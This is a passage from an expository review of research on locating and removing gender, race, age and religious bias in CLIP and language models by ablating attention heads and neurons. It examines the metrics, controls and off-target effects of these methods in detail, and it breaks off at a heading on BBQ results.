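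Their measure, MaxSkew, compares the make-up of the $K$ closest images with the expected make-up. If $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of those images and $q_g$ is its expected share, then

$$\text{MaxSkew@}K = \max_g \ \ln \frac{p_g}{q_g}$$

Suppose 675 of the 900 faces closest to "a photo of a plumber" are men, and the expected share is half. The log of the actual share divided by the expected share is ln(0.75/0.5), or 0.41, for men and negative for women. MaxSkew is the larger value, 0.41. It is zero if every group has its expected share. MaxSkew doesn't show which group is overrepresented, so it would also be 0.41 if 675 of the faces were women.

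The published figures appear to be averages over occupations, multiplied by 100, since the measure itself can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69) with two equal groups. The FairFace figures use the 900 closest images. The table shows each model before and after its high-scoring heads were removed, along with its accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object.

| Model | Heads removed | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Race skew | Gender skew |
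|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32-OpenAI | 8 of 48 | 65.08% → 56.07% | 61.75 → 60.47 | 41.24 → 41.11 |
| ViT-B-32-datacomp | 11 of 48 | 54.95% → 53.14% | 49.20 → 48.32 | 21.35 → 20.97 |
| ViT-B-16-OpenAI | 10 of 48 | 68.22% → 51.70% | 64.61 → 55.55 | 40.19 → 38.21 |
| ViT-B-16-LAION | 13 of 48 | 76.92% → 65.55% | 59.21 → 56.72 | 43.55 → 43.11 |
| ViT-L-14-OpenAI | 16 of 64 | 78.28% → 75.66% | 59.28 → 59.75 | 34.70 → 32.23 |
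| ViT-L-14-LAION | 21 of 64 | 83.37% → 80.07% | 61.92 → 55.59 | 43.02 → 39.17 |

Skew fell in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but four of the falls were smaller than one point, and race skew rose slightly in ViT-L-14-OpenAI. *Pruning the Paradox* describes this as a consistent reduction for both race and gender across all models. The largest fall, for race in ViT-B-16-OpenAI, corresponds to the most overrepresented race going from 1.91 to 1.74 times its expected share of the closest faces. The fall in gender skew in the same model is equivalent to one gender's share going from 74.7% to 73.3%.

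The team also used *SocialCounterfactuals*, a dataset of 171,000 image-text pairs that Howard and colleagues (2024) generated. Each set of images shows nearly the same scene, such as a person at work, but varies the person's race, gender or physical characteristics. Gender skew fell from 4.05 to 1.22 in ViT-B-32-OpenAI and from 2.42 to 1.62 in ViT-L-14-OpenAI. But it rose from 0.81 to 2.03 in ViT-B-16-OpenAI.

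These changes look large in proportion, but they may come from a few occupations. The gender figures use only the four closest images per occupation, so the smallest possible imbalance is three images of one gender and one of the other, which scores 40.5 on the published scale. If the figures are averages over 104 occupations, 0.81 corresponds to about two occupations with such a split and 2.03 to about five. Even the fall from 4.05 to 1.22 would involve only about seven occupations.

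The names of the removed heads don't explain the changes either. In ViT-B-16-OpenAI they are "Visual" (twice), "Settings" (twice), "Subjects", "Creative", "Stylistic", "Locations", "Colors" and "Animals", none of which refers to race or gender. Several heads labelled "Occupations" or "Professions" in other models had low or middling scores and were not removed. Both large models have a high-scoring head at L23H4, the position to which other researchers traced CLIP's confusion of female doctors with nurses, but it is labelled "Objects" in one model and "People" in the other.

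Perhaps a head that helps CLIP recognise countries also responds to people's appearance, so that removing it reduces race skew. The team could have tested this by measuring skew with only the location heads removed, as they did for accuracy, but they report skew only with all the high-scoring heads removed.

### Whether damage explains the drop

Random rankings of the FairFace photographs would have far less skew than any model in the table, much as random answers score zero on BBQ. Damage to CLIP could therefore reduce skew even if the removed heads had no particular connection with race or gender. The occupations of the people in the photographs are unknown, so we can't check for this damage by measuring accuracy on the same images.

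Other ways of reducing bias in CLIP have had this problem. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) describes earlier methods that lowered MaxSkew but made the model significantly worse at other tasks, and calls the result "over-debiasing".

The table gives some evidence that damage to the model explains the fall in race skew, since ViT-B-16-OpenAI lost the most accuracy on CIFAR-100 and had the largest fall in race skew. Gender skew doesn't follow this pattern. ViT-B-32-OpenAI lost nine points of accuracy while its gender skew barely changed, and ViT-L-14-OpenAI lost fewer than three while its gender skew fell by 2.5. Damage is also a poor explanation for the falls on *SocialCounterfactuals*, because more random rankings would probably raise the skew. Four images picked at random would have an average gender skew of about 29 on the published scale, much higher than any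 reported figure.

Results from six models can't establish whether high-scoring heads are the main contributors to bias, but a matched random control could. The bias tables compare each model only with its own pruned version. They don't include the effect of removing random or low-scoring heads, although the team tested how both removals affect accuracy. The study therefore never measured how much the other heads contribute to bias.

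Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, use a method less open to this objection. They look for heads that carry a misleading cue, such as gender or the background of a picture, and switch those off. They also strengthen heads that carry task-relevant information. For the group on which the model is least accurate, they report a gain of over 50% in accuracy compared with other methods that need no retraining. General damage to the model is unlikely to improve accuracy for that group.

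### Choosing heads by their effect on bias

Engineers who want to reduce bias can ignore names altogether and choose heads by what happens when they remove them. Most work of this kind concerns language models, where people originally pruned heads to make models smaller and faster. In 2023, Zayed and colleagues proposed a method called FASP, which also takes fairness into account. It removes each head $h$ in turn from a model $M$ and measures the effect on bias:

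$$z(h) = \text{bias}(M) - \text{bias}(M \text{ without } h)$$

FASP protects the heads that matter most for predicting text, usually the top 30%, and prunes the remaining heads with the highest $z$. Its weakness is that the effects of removing heads don't simply add up, so removing two heads together may do serious harm even if removing either one alone is safe.

Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, search for good combinations instead. Llama-2 7B, the largest of their six models, has 1,024 heads and therefore $2^{1024}$ possible combinations, and a full test of one takes about 13 minutes. So they tested 27,493 random combinations on a sample of the data and trained two small networks to predict the results. One predicts bias and the other predicts perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. With these networks they could assess nearly 3,000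 combinations a second. Their search adds or drops one head at a time to minimise

$$\epsilon \cdot \text{bias} + (1-\epsilon) \cdot \text{perplexity}$$

Early on, the search often accepts a change for the worse so it doesn't get stuck on the first decent combination. At the end, the team prunes the actual model and measures its bias and perplexity directly.

Their bias measure starts from prompts that mention people of different gender identities. A classifier rates the toxicity of the text that the model writes in response, and the bias is the sum of each group's distance from the average:

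$$\text{bias} = \sum_g \left| T_g - \bar{T} \right|$$

where $T_g$ is the average toxicity for group $g$ and $\bar{T}$ is the average over groups. A model that is equally toxic about everyone has a bias of zero.

The largest reduction was 40.8%, for GPT-J 6B. In four of the six models, the search found a combination with both lower bias and lower perplexity than FASP's. FASP had slightly lower bias for GPT-Neo 125M and slightly lower perplexity for Llama-2 7B. All six models are small and old by current standards.

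Meaningless text has low bias by default, so choosing a model by its bias score alone can favour a damaged one. Dasu and colleagues therefore included perplexity in their search as well as bias. When the search minimised bias alone, it reduced the bias of GPT-Neo 125M to 0.196 but raised the model's perplexity to about 20 million. With perplexity included, the bias was 0.236 and the perplexity 42.

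They also compared their results with random pruning of up to 20% of the heads and two standard methods for removing the heads that seem least important for performance. All three did worse than both FASP and the new search, even though the team reported the best result it found with random pruning. The results suggest that the choice of heads matters for bias in these language models. The CLIP study lacks this kind of comparison. The controls here weren't fully matched, though, since random pruning didn't have to remove the same number of heads from the same layers.

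The team measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, so the scores indicate whether a pruned model still predicts encyclopedic prose, but not whether the model's answers about transgender people, for instance, have become less useful. The search did not, however, require knowing what any of the removed heads did, and the combinations chosen to reduce gender bias also reduced bias based on race, nationality, sexual orientation and age, by up to 65%.

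## The attention head behind CLIP's confusion of female doctors with nurses

Researchers can start from a known bias and look for the heads responsible, instead of naming heads first and measuring bias afterwards. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues did this for a large CLIP model that labels most female doctors as nurses (*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, 2026). They traced much of the confusion to one head in the last layer. Switching off that head and three others more than doubled the share of female doctors whom CLIP labelled correctly, but CLIP recognised fewer nurses.

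### Doctors and nurses in the FACET photographs

The photographs come from the *FACET* benchmark (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023). Trained annotators recorded each person's occupation or activity, apparent gender and apparent age, so a "female doctor" here is someone the annotators took to be a woman and a doctor. They could add a second occupation when they were unsure of the first, because a person in scrubs might be a doctor or a nurse.

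Yasser and colleagues dropped ten of the 52 categories, such as "patient" and "student", because CLIP tended to assign them to photographs that belonged in other categories. That left 25,416 photographs of 42 occupations, and CLIP labelled 64.30% of the photographs correctly. CLIP's labels differed significantly between men and women in 19 occupations, and between age groups in seven.

CLIP labelled 78.2% of the 179 female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of the 180 male doctors. It correctly labelled only 13.4% of the female doctors and 37.2% of the male doctors. Even male doctors were labelled nurses slightly more often than doctors, so CLIP has trouble telling the two jobs apart, and it does much worse when the doctor is a woman. It correctly labelled 83.1% of the female nurses and 44.9% of the male nurses.

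Some of this difference may come from the surroundings rather than the person. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues trained classifiers to predict gender in FACET without access to the person's image. The classifiers were right 70.6% of the time from a list of the objects in the picture and 62.1% from the background alone, compared with 50% by chance. If female doctors appear in different settings from male doctors, CLIP could treat them differently without responding directly to their gender.

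### Finding the suspect heads

The search covered CLIP's image transformer, which seems the right place to look. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) found that correcting only this half of CLIP reduced gender bias about as much as correcting both halves.

The transformer has 24 layers of 16 heads. Yasser and colleagues averaged each head's contribution to the image vector over all the photographs of one occupation, then compared this average with the text vectors for the occupation and for demographic groups. Each text vector is an average over five phrases, which for women are "Female person", "Woman", "Feminine face", "Female individual" and "She".

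If $v$ is a head's average vector for an occupation, the comparisons are

$$S_{\text{occ}} = \cos(v, t_{\text{occ}}), \qquad S_d = \cos(v, t_d)$$

where $t_{\text{occ}}$ is the text vector for the occupation and $t_d$ is the one for demographic group $d$. A head becomes a suspect if it meets two conditions for at least one occupation:

$$|S_{d_1}| - |S_{d_2}| > \tau_{\text{gap}}, \qquad |S_{\text{occ}}| > \tau_{\text{occ}}$$

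Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the groups with the largest and second-largest $|S_d|$. The first condition excludes heads that respond about equally to "man", "woman" and "non-binary person". The second excludes heads with almost no connection to the occupation.

With the thresholds the team chose, four heads were suspects for gender: L21H2, L21H10, L22H14 and L23H4. The numbers are the layer and the head, counting from zero, so L23H4 is in the last layer.

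As a separate check, the team used TextSpan, the algorithm that describes heads in words by choosing from a list of descriptions. They added occupations and demographic groups to the list, and the descriptions TextSpan chose for L23H4 included "A photo of a woman" and the equivalent for men.

The team then mean-ablated the suspected heads, replacing each head's term in the final sum with its average over all the photographs. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) used the same approach. Later layers still received each head's original output. This makes little difference for L23H4, since no attention layer follows it, but permanently removing the heads in layer 21 could have further effects that the experiment didn't measure.

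### Measuring the difference with Cramér's V

For each true occupation, the team tabulated which labels CLIP gave to men and to women. Grouping the less common labels together gives this table for doctors, with counts worked out from the published percentages:

| | Labelled doctor | Labelled nurse | Other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 male doctors | 67 | 71 | 42 |
| 179 female doctors | 24 | 140 | 15 |

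If gender made no difference, about 105 of the women would have the label "nurse". The chi-squared statistic adds up such discrepancies between the observed counts $O$ and the expected counts $E$, and Cramér's V rescales the total to run from 0 to 1:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(\min(G,K)-1)}}$$

$N$ is the number of people, $G$ the number of groups, and $K$ the number of labels. The table gives a V of 0.39, and the published figure, which keeps all the labels separate, is 0.399.

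V measures whether labels depend on gender, not whether they are correct, so a model that called every doctor a nurse would have a V of zero.

The overall V is harder to interpret. Yasser and colleagues say the value that guided their search is an average over the significantly biased occupations, but the overall value they published, 0.381, can't be that average, because only nurses and doctors score above 0.3. It may come from a single table of all the predictions. It would then partly reflect which jobs men and women have in the photographs, so even a perfect classifier would score above zero.

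### What ablation changed

Ablating the four heads lowered the overall V for gender from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.30% to 64.72%, which is roughly 100 more photographs classified correctly. As a matched control, the team ablated four randomly chosen heads, two from layer 21 and one each from layers 22 and 23, and repeated this ten times. The average V stayed at 0.381, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and average accuracy was 64.16%.

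Comparing against random heads from the same layers is a demanding test, because Gandelsman and colleagues found that only the last four attention layers have much direct effect on CLIP's output. Random heads from the whole network would mostly have had little effect, so almost any set of late heads would have seemed important by comparison.

The effect on doctors was much larger than the effect on the overall figure.

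| Heads ablated | V | Men labelled doctor | Men labelled nurse | Women labelled doctor | Women labelled nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 37.2% | 39.4% | 13.4% | 78.2% |
| L23H4 | 0.237 | 38.3% | 37.8% | 26.3% | 60.9% |
| L21H2 | 0.355 | 36.7% | 39.4% | 14.0% | 74.3% |
| L21H10 | 0.356 | 37.8% | 38.9% | 16.2% | 73.7% |
| L22H14 | 0.402 | 36.7% | 39.4% | 13.4% | 78.8% |
| All four | 0.212 | 38.3% | 36.7% | 29.6% | 55.3% |

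Ablating L23H4 alone nearly doubled the share of female doctors that CLIP labelled correctly. With all four heads ablated, the gap between men and women in correct labels fell from 23.8 percentage points to 8.7. The men's accuracy also rose slightly, so the gap didn't narrow at their expense. CLIP labelled 41 fewer of the women as nurses and 29 more as doctors, so the other 12 moved to different wrong labels. It still labelled more than half of the female doctors as nurses.

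The heads' descriptions did not reliably predict the size of these effects. In Gandelsman and colleagues' list, the top two descriptions for L21H2 are "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man", yet ablating it led CLIP to correctly classify only one more female doctor. Ablating L21H10, which has descriptions such as "Joyful toddlers", helped slightly more. Ablating L22H14, which has descriptions about silver, white and the play of light, made no useful difference.

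### Choosing the heads on the test data

Yasser and colleagues chose their two thresholds by trying 40 values of one and 60 of the other, ablating the resulting heads each time. They kept the combination with the lowest V among those that didn't reduce accuracy. They used the same photographs to choose the thresholds and to report the results, so some of the improvement could be luck.

They acknowledge this risk and offer three defences. The first is that the search chose thresholds, not heads, because the heads' alignment with the text vectors doesn't depend on the ablation results. This is weak, since different thresholds select different sets of heads, so the search did choose between those sets. The second defence is the random control, and the third is that TextSpan and the changes in individual occupations support the same conclusion.

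The random control is more convincing for V than for accuracy. The suspects lowered V by 0.019, more than nine times the standard deviation among random sets. If the results for random sets are normally distributed, even the best of 2,400 would lower V by only about 0.007. But under the same assumption, about one random set in fifty would match the suspects' accuracy, so a search could easily find one by chance.

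An earlier experiment by Gandelsman and colleagues shows how much reporting only the best of several results can matter. They used pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, where CLIP often judges the bird by its background. Ablating heads that respond to places raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. They also ablated five random sets of ten heads and reported only the best result, which was 57.7%. Ablating the chosen heads still worked far better, but a random ablation can look like a modest success when only the best result is reported.

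Yasser and colleagues report the random control only for the overall figures, not for doctors specifically, so it remains possible that some other late heads would help female doctors as well.

Two other studies provide independent evidence for L23H4. A year before Yasser and colleagues, Yeo and colleagues used computer-generated pictures and a different search to identify L23H4 as the main gender head in a CLIP model of this design. Yasser and colleagues are therefore mistaken in writing that nobody had previously located the components responsible for demographic bias in this kind of model. Madasu and colleagues also removed L23H4, among other heads, from the large LAION-trained CLIP, the model in which gender skew among faces fell most.

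### Where the errors went

Ablating the four heads raised accuracy by 7.6 percentage points for doctors and 5.7 for soldiers, but lowered it by 5.4 for nurses. Of the 19 occupations with significant gender bias, 11 improved, seven got worse and one stayed the same. Average accuracy across the 19 rose from 58.1% to 58.7%.

The loss for nurses follows from how CLIP scores labels. Suppose a head contributes $c$ to a photograph's vector and $\bar{c}$ on average. Leaving out rescaling steps, ablation changes the lead of "nurse" over "doctor" by

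$$(t_{\text{nurse}} - t_{\text{doctor}}) \cdot (\bar{c} - c)$$

If $c$ depends only on the person's gender, this change is the same for a female doctor and a female nurse, so it can correct the doctor's label but make the nurse's wrong. This is a case of entanglement, in which a model uses the same component for wanted and unwanted behaviour. Gender does help predict who is a nurse in these photographs, and the change removes that information along with the stereotype.

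Yasser and colleagues link the loss to male nurses but don't report the results for nurses by gender. The formula suggests that female nurses lost more. FACET contains about three times as many apparent men as apparent women, so the average $\bar{c}$ is probably close to the head's usual output for men, and ablation changes men's scores less than women's. The results for doctors fit this pattern, since they barely changed for men. If the pattern also holds for nurses, the gap between female and male nurses narrowed because the women did worse.

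The harm to another group is clearer among craftsmen. CLIP had labelled 38.6% of female craftsmen as sellers, compared with 14.2% of the men. Ablating the four heads raised the women's accuracy from 31.6% to 41.1% and lowered the men's from 41.5% to 38.6%, leaving the women 2.5 points ahead. Because there were 598 men and only 158 women, 15 women gained a correct label and 17 men lost one.

Yasser and colleagues conclude that ablation is a way to diagnose bias, not cure it. Ablating a head removes everything it contributes, including what is useful, and can leave the model biased in a different direction.

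The ablation's effect on non-binary people is unknown. Only 55 of the photographs show someone whom annotators perceived as non-binary, with at most ten in any occupation, and the team required 20 people per group for a statistical test. The method still used a non-binary category to help select the heads, through phrases such as "Androgynous face".

### Age bias among guards

The same search found three candidate heads for age: L21H5, L22H4 and, again, L23H4. Ablating them lowered the overall V for age only slightly, from 0.224 to 0.222, but lowered the V for gender by 0.015, mostly because of L23H4.

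CLIP's age bias was largest for guards. It recognised 89.3% of younger guards, 69.1% of middle-aged guards and 44.8% of older guards. Ablating all three heads left the figure for older guards unchanged and raised V from 0.238 to 0.247. Ablating L23H4 alone raised V to 0.252. This is an off-target effect, meaning a change in a group or behaviour that the intervention wasn't aimed at.

The evidence for this effect is thin. There were only 29 older guards, and CLIP's accuracy on them fell from 44.8% to 41.4%, a difference of one guard. It also recognised about seven fewer of the 460 middle-aged guards. Gustafson and colleagues give no results for older guards because they don't report groups of fewer than 50 in their own tests. There is also no random control for guards.

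Yasser and colleagues suggest that CLIP spreads information about age over many heads, but they accept that their search may be bad at finding age heads. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, which briefly adjusts CLIP for each query and rewards balanced search results when the query seems sensitive to bias. In a smaller CLIP model, this cut gender skew on FACET's photographs of people at work from 0.478 to 0.053, but age skew barely changed, from 0.744 to 0.742. Age bias can evidently be reduced in some cases, because the same method cut age skew from 0.421 to 0.151 on a collection of face photographs.

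### Strengthening some heads while removing others

Yeo and colleagues' method, Locate-Then-Correct, is meant to make up for what ablation removes. They tested it for gender bias on computer-generated pictures of men and women in each of 177 occupations. Each occupation has an alternative label more common for the other gender, such as "flight attendant" for "pilot".

The method starts with pictures that go against the stereotype, such as female pilots. For each one, it finds the head that contributes most to CLIP's choice between the two labels. Heads that come first more often when CLIP is wrong are suspects, and the method replaces their output with its average. Heads that come first more often when CLIP is right presumably help it recognise the job, so the method strengthens them. To do this, GPT-4o lists visual differences between the two occupations, and CLIP's text transformer turns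 each difference into a direction $u$. The method then doubles the part of the head's output that lies along $u$:

$$c \leftarrow c + \frac{c \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\,u$$

Yeo and colleagues used 25 occupations to find the heads and the other 152 to test the result, so they did not choose heads using the test data. The table shows the large CLIP model's average difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points.

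| Change to the model | Ten worst occupations | All test occupations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 12.9 |
| Suspect heads ablated | 43.7 | 10.7 |
| Helpful heads strengthened | 24.8 | 10.3 |
| Both | 18.0 | 9.8 |
| Both, on random heads | 35.3 | 14.6 |

The first column exaggerates the benefit because the team picked the ten occupations where the unmodified model had the largest gaps, and extreme values tend to shrink after almost any change. Applying both steps to random heads cut the gap in these occupations to 35.3 points, which is lower than the gap after ablating the right heads, even though the gap across all occupations grew. In the second column, which is more reliable, the full method reduced the gap by about a quarter. Ablation alone achieved more than two thirds of that reduction.

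A reduction of this size doesn't require locating heads. A method by Chuang and colleagues, which adjusts CLIP's text vectors and not its heads, reduced the gap across all occupations to 9.2 points, although it helped less with the ten worst occupations.

These figures don't show whether the gaps closed because the worse-off gender did better. Yeo and colleagues also report accuracy for the bird pictures, where the full method raised the large model's accuracy for the worst-off combination from 44.5% to 74.6% and its average from 72.3% to 84.1%. Ablation alone raised that combination's accuracy only to 51.8%. Yeo and colleagues didn't measure how the gender correction affected people of different ages or races, so they couldn't have detected an off-target effect like the possible one among guards.

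## Switching off neurons linked to gender, race or religion

Ablating heads linked to gender made CLIP worse at recognising nurses. The problem is more acute in language models, because some gendered answers are right by definition. For example, "she" is a correct continuation of "The sister is nice, isn't", but a model that continues "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she" is relying on a stereotype. An engineer who switches off the neurons behind the second answer would want the model to keep giving the first.

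*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) tested whether it does, using 6,992 short prompts from a collection of 91,490. Each prompt gives one sign of gender, such as a name, and calls for another, such as a pronoun. A prompt counts as stereotyped if it involves a job or trait that people associate with one gender, such as "plumber" or "nurturing", and as factual otherwise. The factual prompts include first names, so "Mary" counts as female, although a name doesn't establish anyone's gender. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, two open language models that are small by current standards.

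### Circuits for factual and stereotyped gender

A circuit is a part of a network that can do a particular task more or less by itself. To find one, researchers treat the network as a graph. The nodes are components, such as attention heads and feed-forward layers, and the edges are the connections through which one component's output reaches another. Veloso and Schütze paired each prompt with an altered version whose subject has the opposite gender, and scored the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

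$$(z'_u - z_u)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the token vectors of the original and altered prompts, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on each, and $L$ measures how well the model does the task. The first factor is how much the output of $u$ changes when the subject's gender changes. The second is how much a small change at $v$ would affect the answer, averaged over $m = 5$ steps between the two prompts. An edge gets a high score only if both factors are large.

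They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring edges that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance when they ablate all the others. The share of performance that a circuit keeps is its faithfulness. These circuits are small, and one with 10,000 edges has less than 1% of the model's edges.

Veloso and Schütze tested whether stereotypes have their own circuit by measuring cross-task faithfulness, which is how well the circuit for one task performs another. A circuit specific to stereotypes should fail at factual tasks. In Llama, they took the circuit that names the gender of a stereotyped subject ("The nurse identifies as female") and used it to name the gender that a pronoun implies ("She identifies as female"). Its faithfulness was 1.0, so it fully reproduced the model's performance on the factual task, and it did better than the circuit they had found for that task. Circuits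 for words like "sister" also did well on stereotyped prompts.

Some of this overlap may come from the method. Both tasks end in the same few words, so both circuits must include the parts that produce "female" and "male". Circuits for naming a gender kept 77.2% of performance on average when applied to other prompts about naming a gender, and 72.9% on prompts that call for a pronoun. The altered prompts are a bigger concern, because they replaced stereotyped subjects with words such as "male" or "woman", and so compared a stereotyped word with a factually gendered one. A circuit found this way will probably include components that handle factual gender, even if the model also has separate ones for stereotypes.

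### Fifty neurons in Llama

The neuron experiments don't use altered prompts, so they avoid this problem. To choose neurons, Veloso and Schütze used integrated gradients, which estimates how much of an answer's probability is due to one neuron. They raise the neuron's activity in small steps from zero to its actual value $\bar a_n$ and add up the effects on the probability $P$ of the expected answer:

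$$\text{Attr}(n) = \frac{\bar a_n}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar a_n\right)}{\partial a_n}$$

with $m = 20$. The result is positive if the neuron makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. They ranked neurons by their importance for stereotyped answers, as an engineer trying to remove bias would, and set the activity of the top 50 to zero. The table shows how Llama divided its probability between the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word ("they" or "person").

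| Prompts and answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped: expected gender | 67.66% | 47.03% |
| Stereotyped: opposite gender | 28.90% | 23.81% |
| Stereotyped: neutral word | 3.43% | 29.16% |
| Factual: correct gender | 91.49% | 79.86% |
| Factual: wrong gender | 7.17% | 12.38% |
| Factual: neutral word | 1.33% | 7.77% |

Judging by the top half of the table, switching off the neurons appears to have worked. The probability of the stereotyped answer fell by 20.63 points, and that of the neutral word rose by 25.73. The share of prompts on which Llama preferred the stereotyped answer fell from 78.75% to 52.50%. Someone who tested the model only on stereotypes would have no reason to run other tests.

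The bottom half shows that switching off the 50 neurons made Llama less accurate on factual prompts. It had preferred the correct gender on all of them, but with the neurons off, it preferred the wrong gender on about 5% and the neutral word on another 5%.

Before the ablation, Llama gave the stereotyped gender 2.3 times as much probability as the opposite one, and afterwards 2.0 times as much. So when it did name a gender, it followed the stereotype nearly as often as before. On the factual prompts, the ratio of correct to wrong gender roughly halved, from 12.8 to 6.5. The ablation mostly made Llama less likely to name a gender at all, and it weakened the model's ability to tell female words from male ones more than it weakened the stereotypes.

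Switching off 50 random neurons changed nothing. Veloso and Schütze also switched off the most important neurons that appeared only in the stereotyped ranking. This is the obvious repair, because it should leave the factual neurons alone. No prediction changed, and the probability of the stereotyped answer rose slightly, from 67.67% to 67.96%. The neurons that matter for stereotypes in this experiment are therefore the ones that also matter for factual gender, which is stronger evidence of entanglement than the overlap between circuits.

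One neuron in Olmo's last layer is shared in this way, ranking as important for four factual tasks and one stereotyped task. When active, it lowers the scores of "she", "her", "herself" and "woman" and raises those of "spokesman" and "handsome". It has this effect whether the subject is male by definition, like a brother, or only by stereotype, like a plumber.

Mean ablation did less damage in Llama. The probability of the stereotyped answer fell by 6.14 points and that of the correct factual answer by 3.29, which is still more than half as much. In Olmo, mean ablation of 50 neurons lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer from 63.66% to 49.77% and that of the correct factual answer from 90.07% to 57.53%, a drop more than twice as large.

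Olmo's grammar also got worse with only five neurons off. Across a set of stereotyped prompts that call for a pronoun, the total number of personal pronouns among its ten most likely next words fell from 308 to 130, while the number of verbs rose from 232 to 344.

### Why a bias benchmark can miss the damage

Researchers who ablate neurons to reduce bias have often tested the results on StereoSet, a benchmark that D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, explains with examples. Each item has three possible completions. For a sentence about what "the Hispanic" is usually like, they are "dirty" (the stereotype), "clean" (its opposite) and "paper" (unrelated). The stereotype score, SS, is the percentage of items for which the model finds the stereotype more likely than its opposite, and the ideal is 50. The language modelling score, LMS, is the percentage for which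 it prefers a meaningful completion to the unrelated one, and the ideal is 100. A combined score called iCAT rewards both:

$$\text{iCAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100 - \text{SS})}{50}$$

Suppose a model has a language modeling score (LMS) of 90 and a stereotype score (SS) of 65, which gives an idealized CAT score (iCAT) of 63. An ablation lowers the LMS to 88 and the SS to 55, and the iCAT rises to 79.2. The LMS is meant to detect damage to the model, but it only detects damage severe enough to make the model prefer an irrelevant word, such as "paper", as a description of a person. An ablation could therefore remove the model's knowledge that sisters are female and still raise the iCAT.

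Veloso and Schütze tested their altered Llama on 104 of StereoSet's gender items. With 50 neurons off, the probability of the stereotyped completion fell from 65.26% to 62.60% and that of its opposite rose from 26.27% to 27.60%. Neither change was statistically significant, but both were in the direction that would score as less biased on a benchmark. Veloso and Schütze also used DiFair, a benchmark that separates sentences with a clear gender from sentences without one. With only ten neurons off, the difference between Llama's probabilities for male and female words shrank significantly in sentences with a clear gender, from 45.57 to 40.31 points. It did not change significantly in the other sentences, where a smaller difference would have been an improvement.

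D'Souza's experiments show that neurons can look closely connected with stereotypes and still have little influence on them. D'Souza first compared each GPT-2 unit's activity on stereotyped completions with its activity on the other two kinds. Some ratios exceeded 700,000, although a ratio can be that large just because the unit was almost inactive on one of the other completions. D'Souza then switched off the 100 highest-ranked units of each type, one at a time. The average effect on the probability of the stereotype was 0.03% or less, and in 41% to 51% of cases the stereotype became more likely.

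The second experiment trained a separate classifier to tell stereotyped sentences from their opposites using the activity of attention heads. Removing about 5% of the units reduced its accuracy to chance. But switching off the units most useful to the classifier inside the language model hardly changed the average SS on StereoSet, which fell from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2. D'Souza attributes this to many units carrying the same information, much of which is already present in the token vectors before the first layer. The units that help a classifier recognise stereotypes also may not be the ones that make a model produce them.

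### A score that ignores direction

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, choose neurons by how strongly they react to a person's group. They wrote 70 pairs of English prompts that differ only in one word for age, gender, appearance, race or religion. In one pair, a man or a woman approaches an officer in the street, and the model has to continue from "The officer assumed". For each pair $p$, they average neuron $n$'s activity over the whole prompt, which gives $\mu(a^{(1)}_{n,p})$ and $\mu(a^{(2)}_{n,p})$ for the two versions. The neuron's BiasScore for a category with a set of pairs $P$ is

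$$\text{BiasScore}_n = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left|\mu\left(a^{(1)}_{n,p}\right) - \mu\left(a^{(2)}_{n,p}\right)\right|$$

The absolute value is a problem because it measures how much a neuron reacts but not what the reaction does. An invented example with three neurons illustrates this. The model must judge whether an applicant, described in the prompt as Christian or Muslim, is dishonest. The fifth column shows how much one unit of each neuron's activity changes the score for "dishonest". The last column shows how much more the neuron adds to that score for the Muslim applicant than for the Christian one.

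| Neuron | Activity, Christian | Activity, Muslim | BiasScore | Effect per unit | Added bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +1 | +0.6 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1 | +0.4 |

Together, the three neurons make the Muslim applicant's score 0.5 higher than the Christian's. If an engineer switches off P, the neuron with the highest BiasScore, the difference becomes −0.1, a slight bias against the Christian. Switching off both P and Q brings it back to +0.4, because Q had been counteracting the stereotype. The difference reaches zero only when all three are off. The bias can therefore reverse and then return as the engineer switches off more neurons.

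Martra and colleagues recognise this problem and propose a score that keeps the sign of the difference in activity. That wouldn't be enough in the example, because P and Q are both more active for the Muslim applicant but have opposite effects, while R is less active but has the same effect as P. The engineer also needs to know how each neuron affects the answer.

Integrated gradients includes this information. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (Voria, Openja and colleagues, 2026) used it to find neurons that make stereotyped completions more likely in BERT, an older kind of language model. Martra and colleagues report that the study found one to three such neurons per stereotype, and that switching them off consistently made the model less confident in the stereotype. The method also had little effect on software-engineering tasks. But Voria and colleagues left the connection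 between biased and factual neurons to future work, so their model could have the same kind of damage that Veloso and Schütze found.

### Results on BBQ

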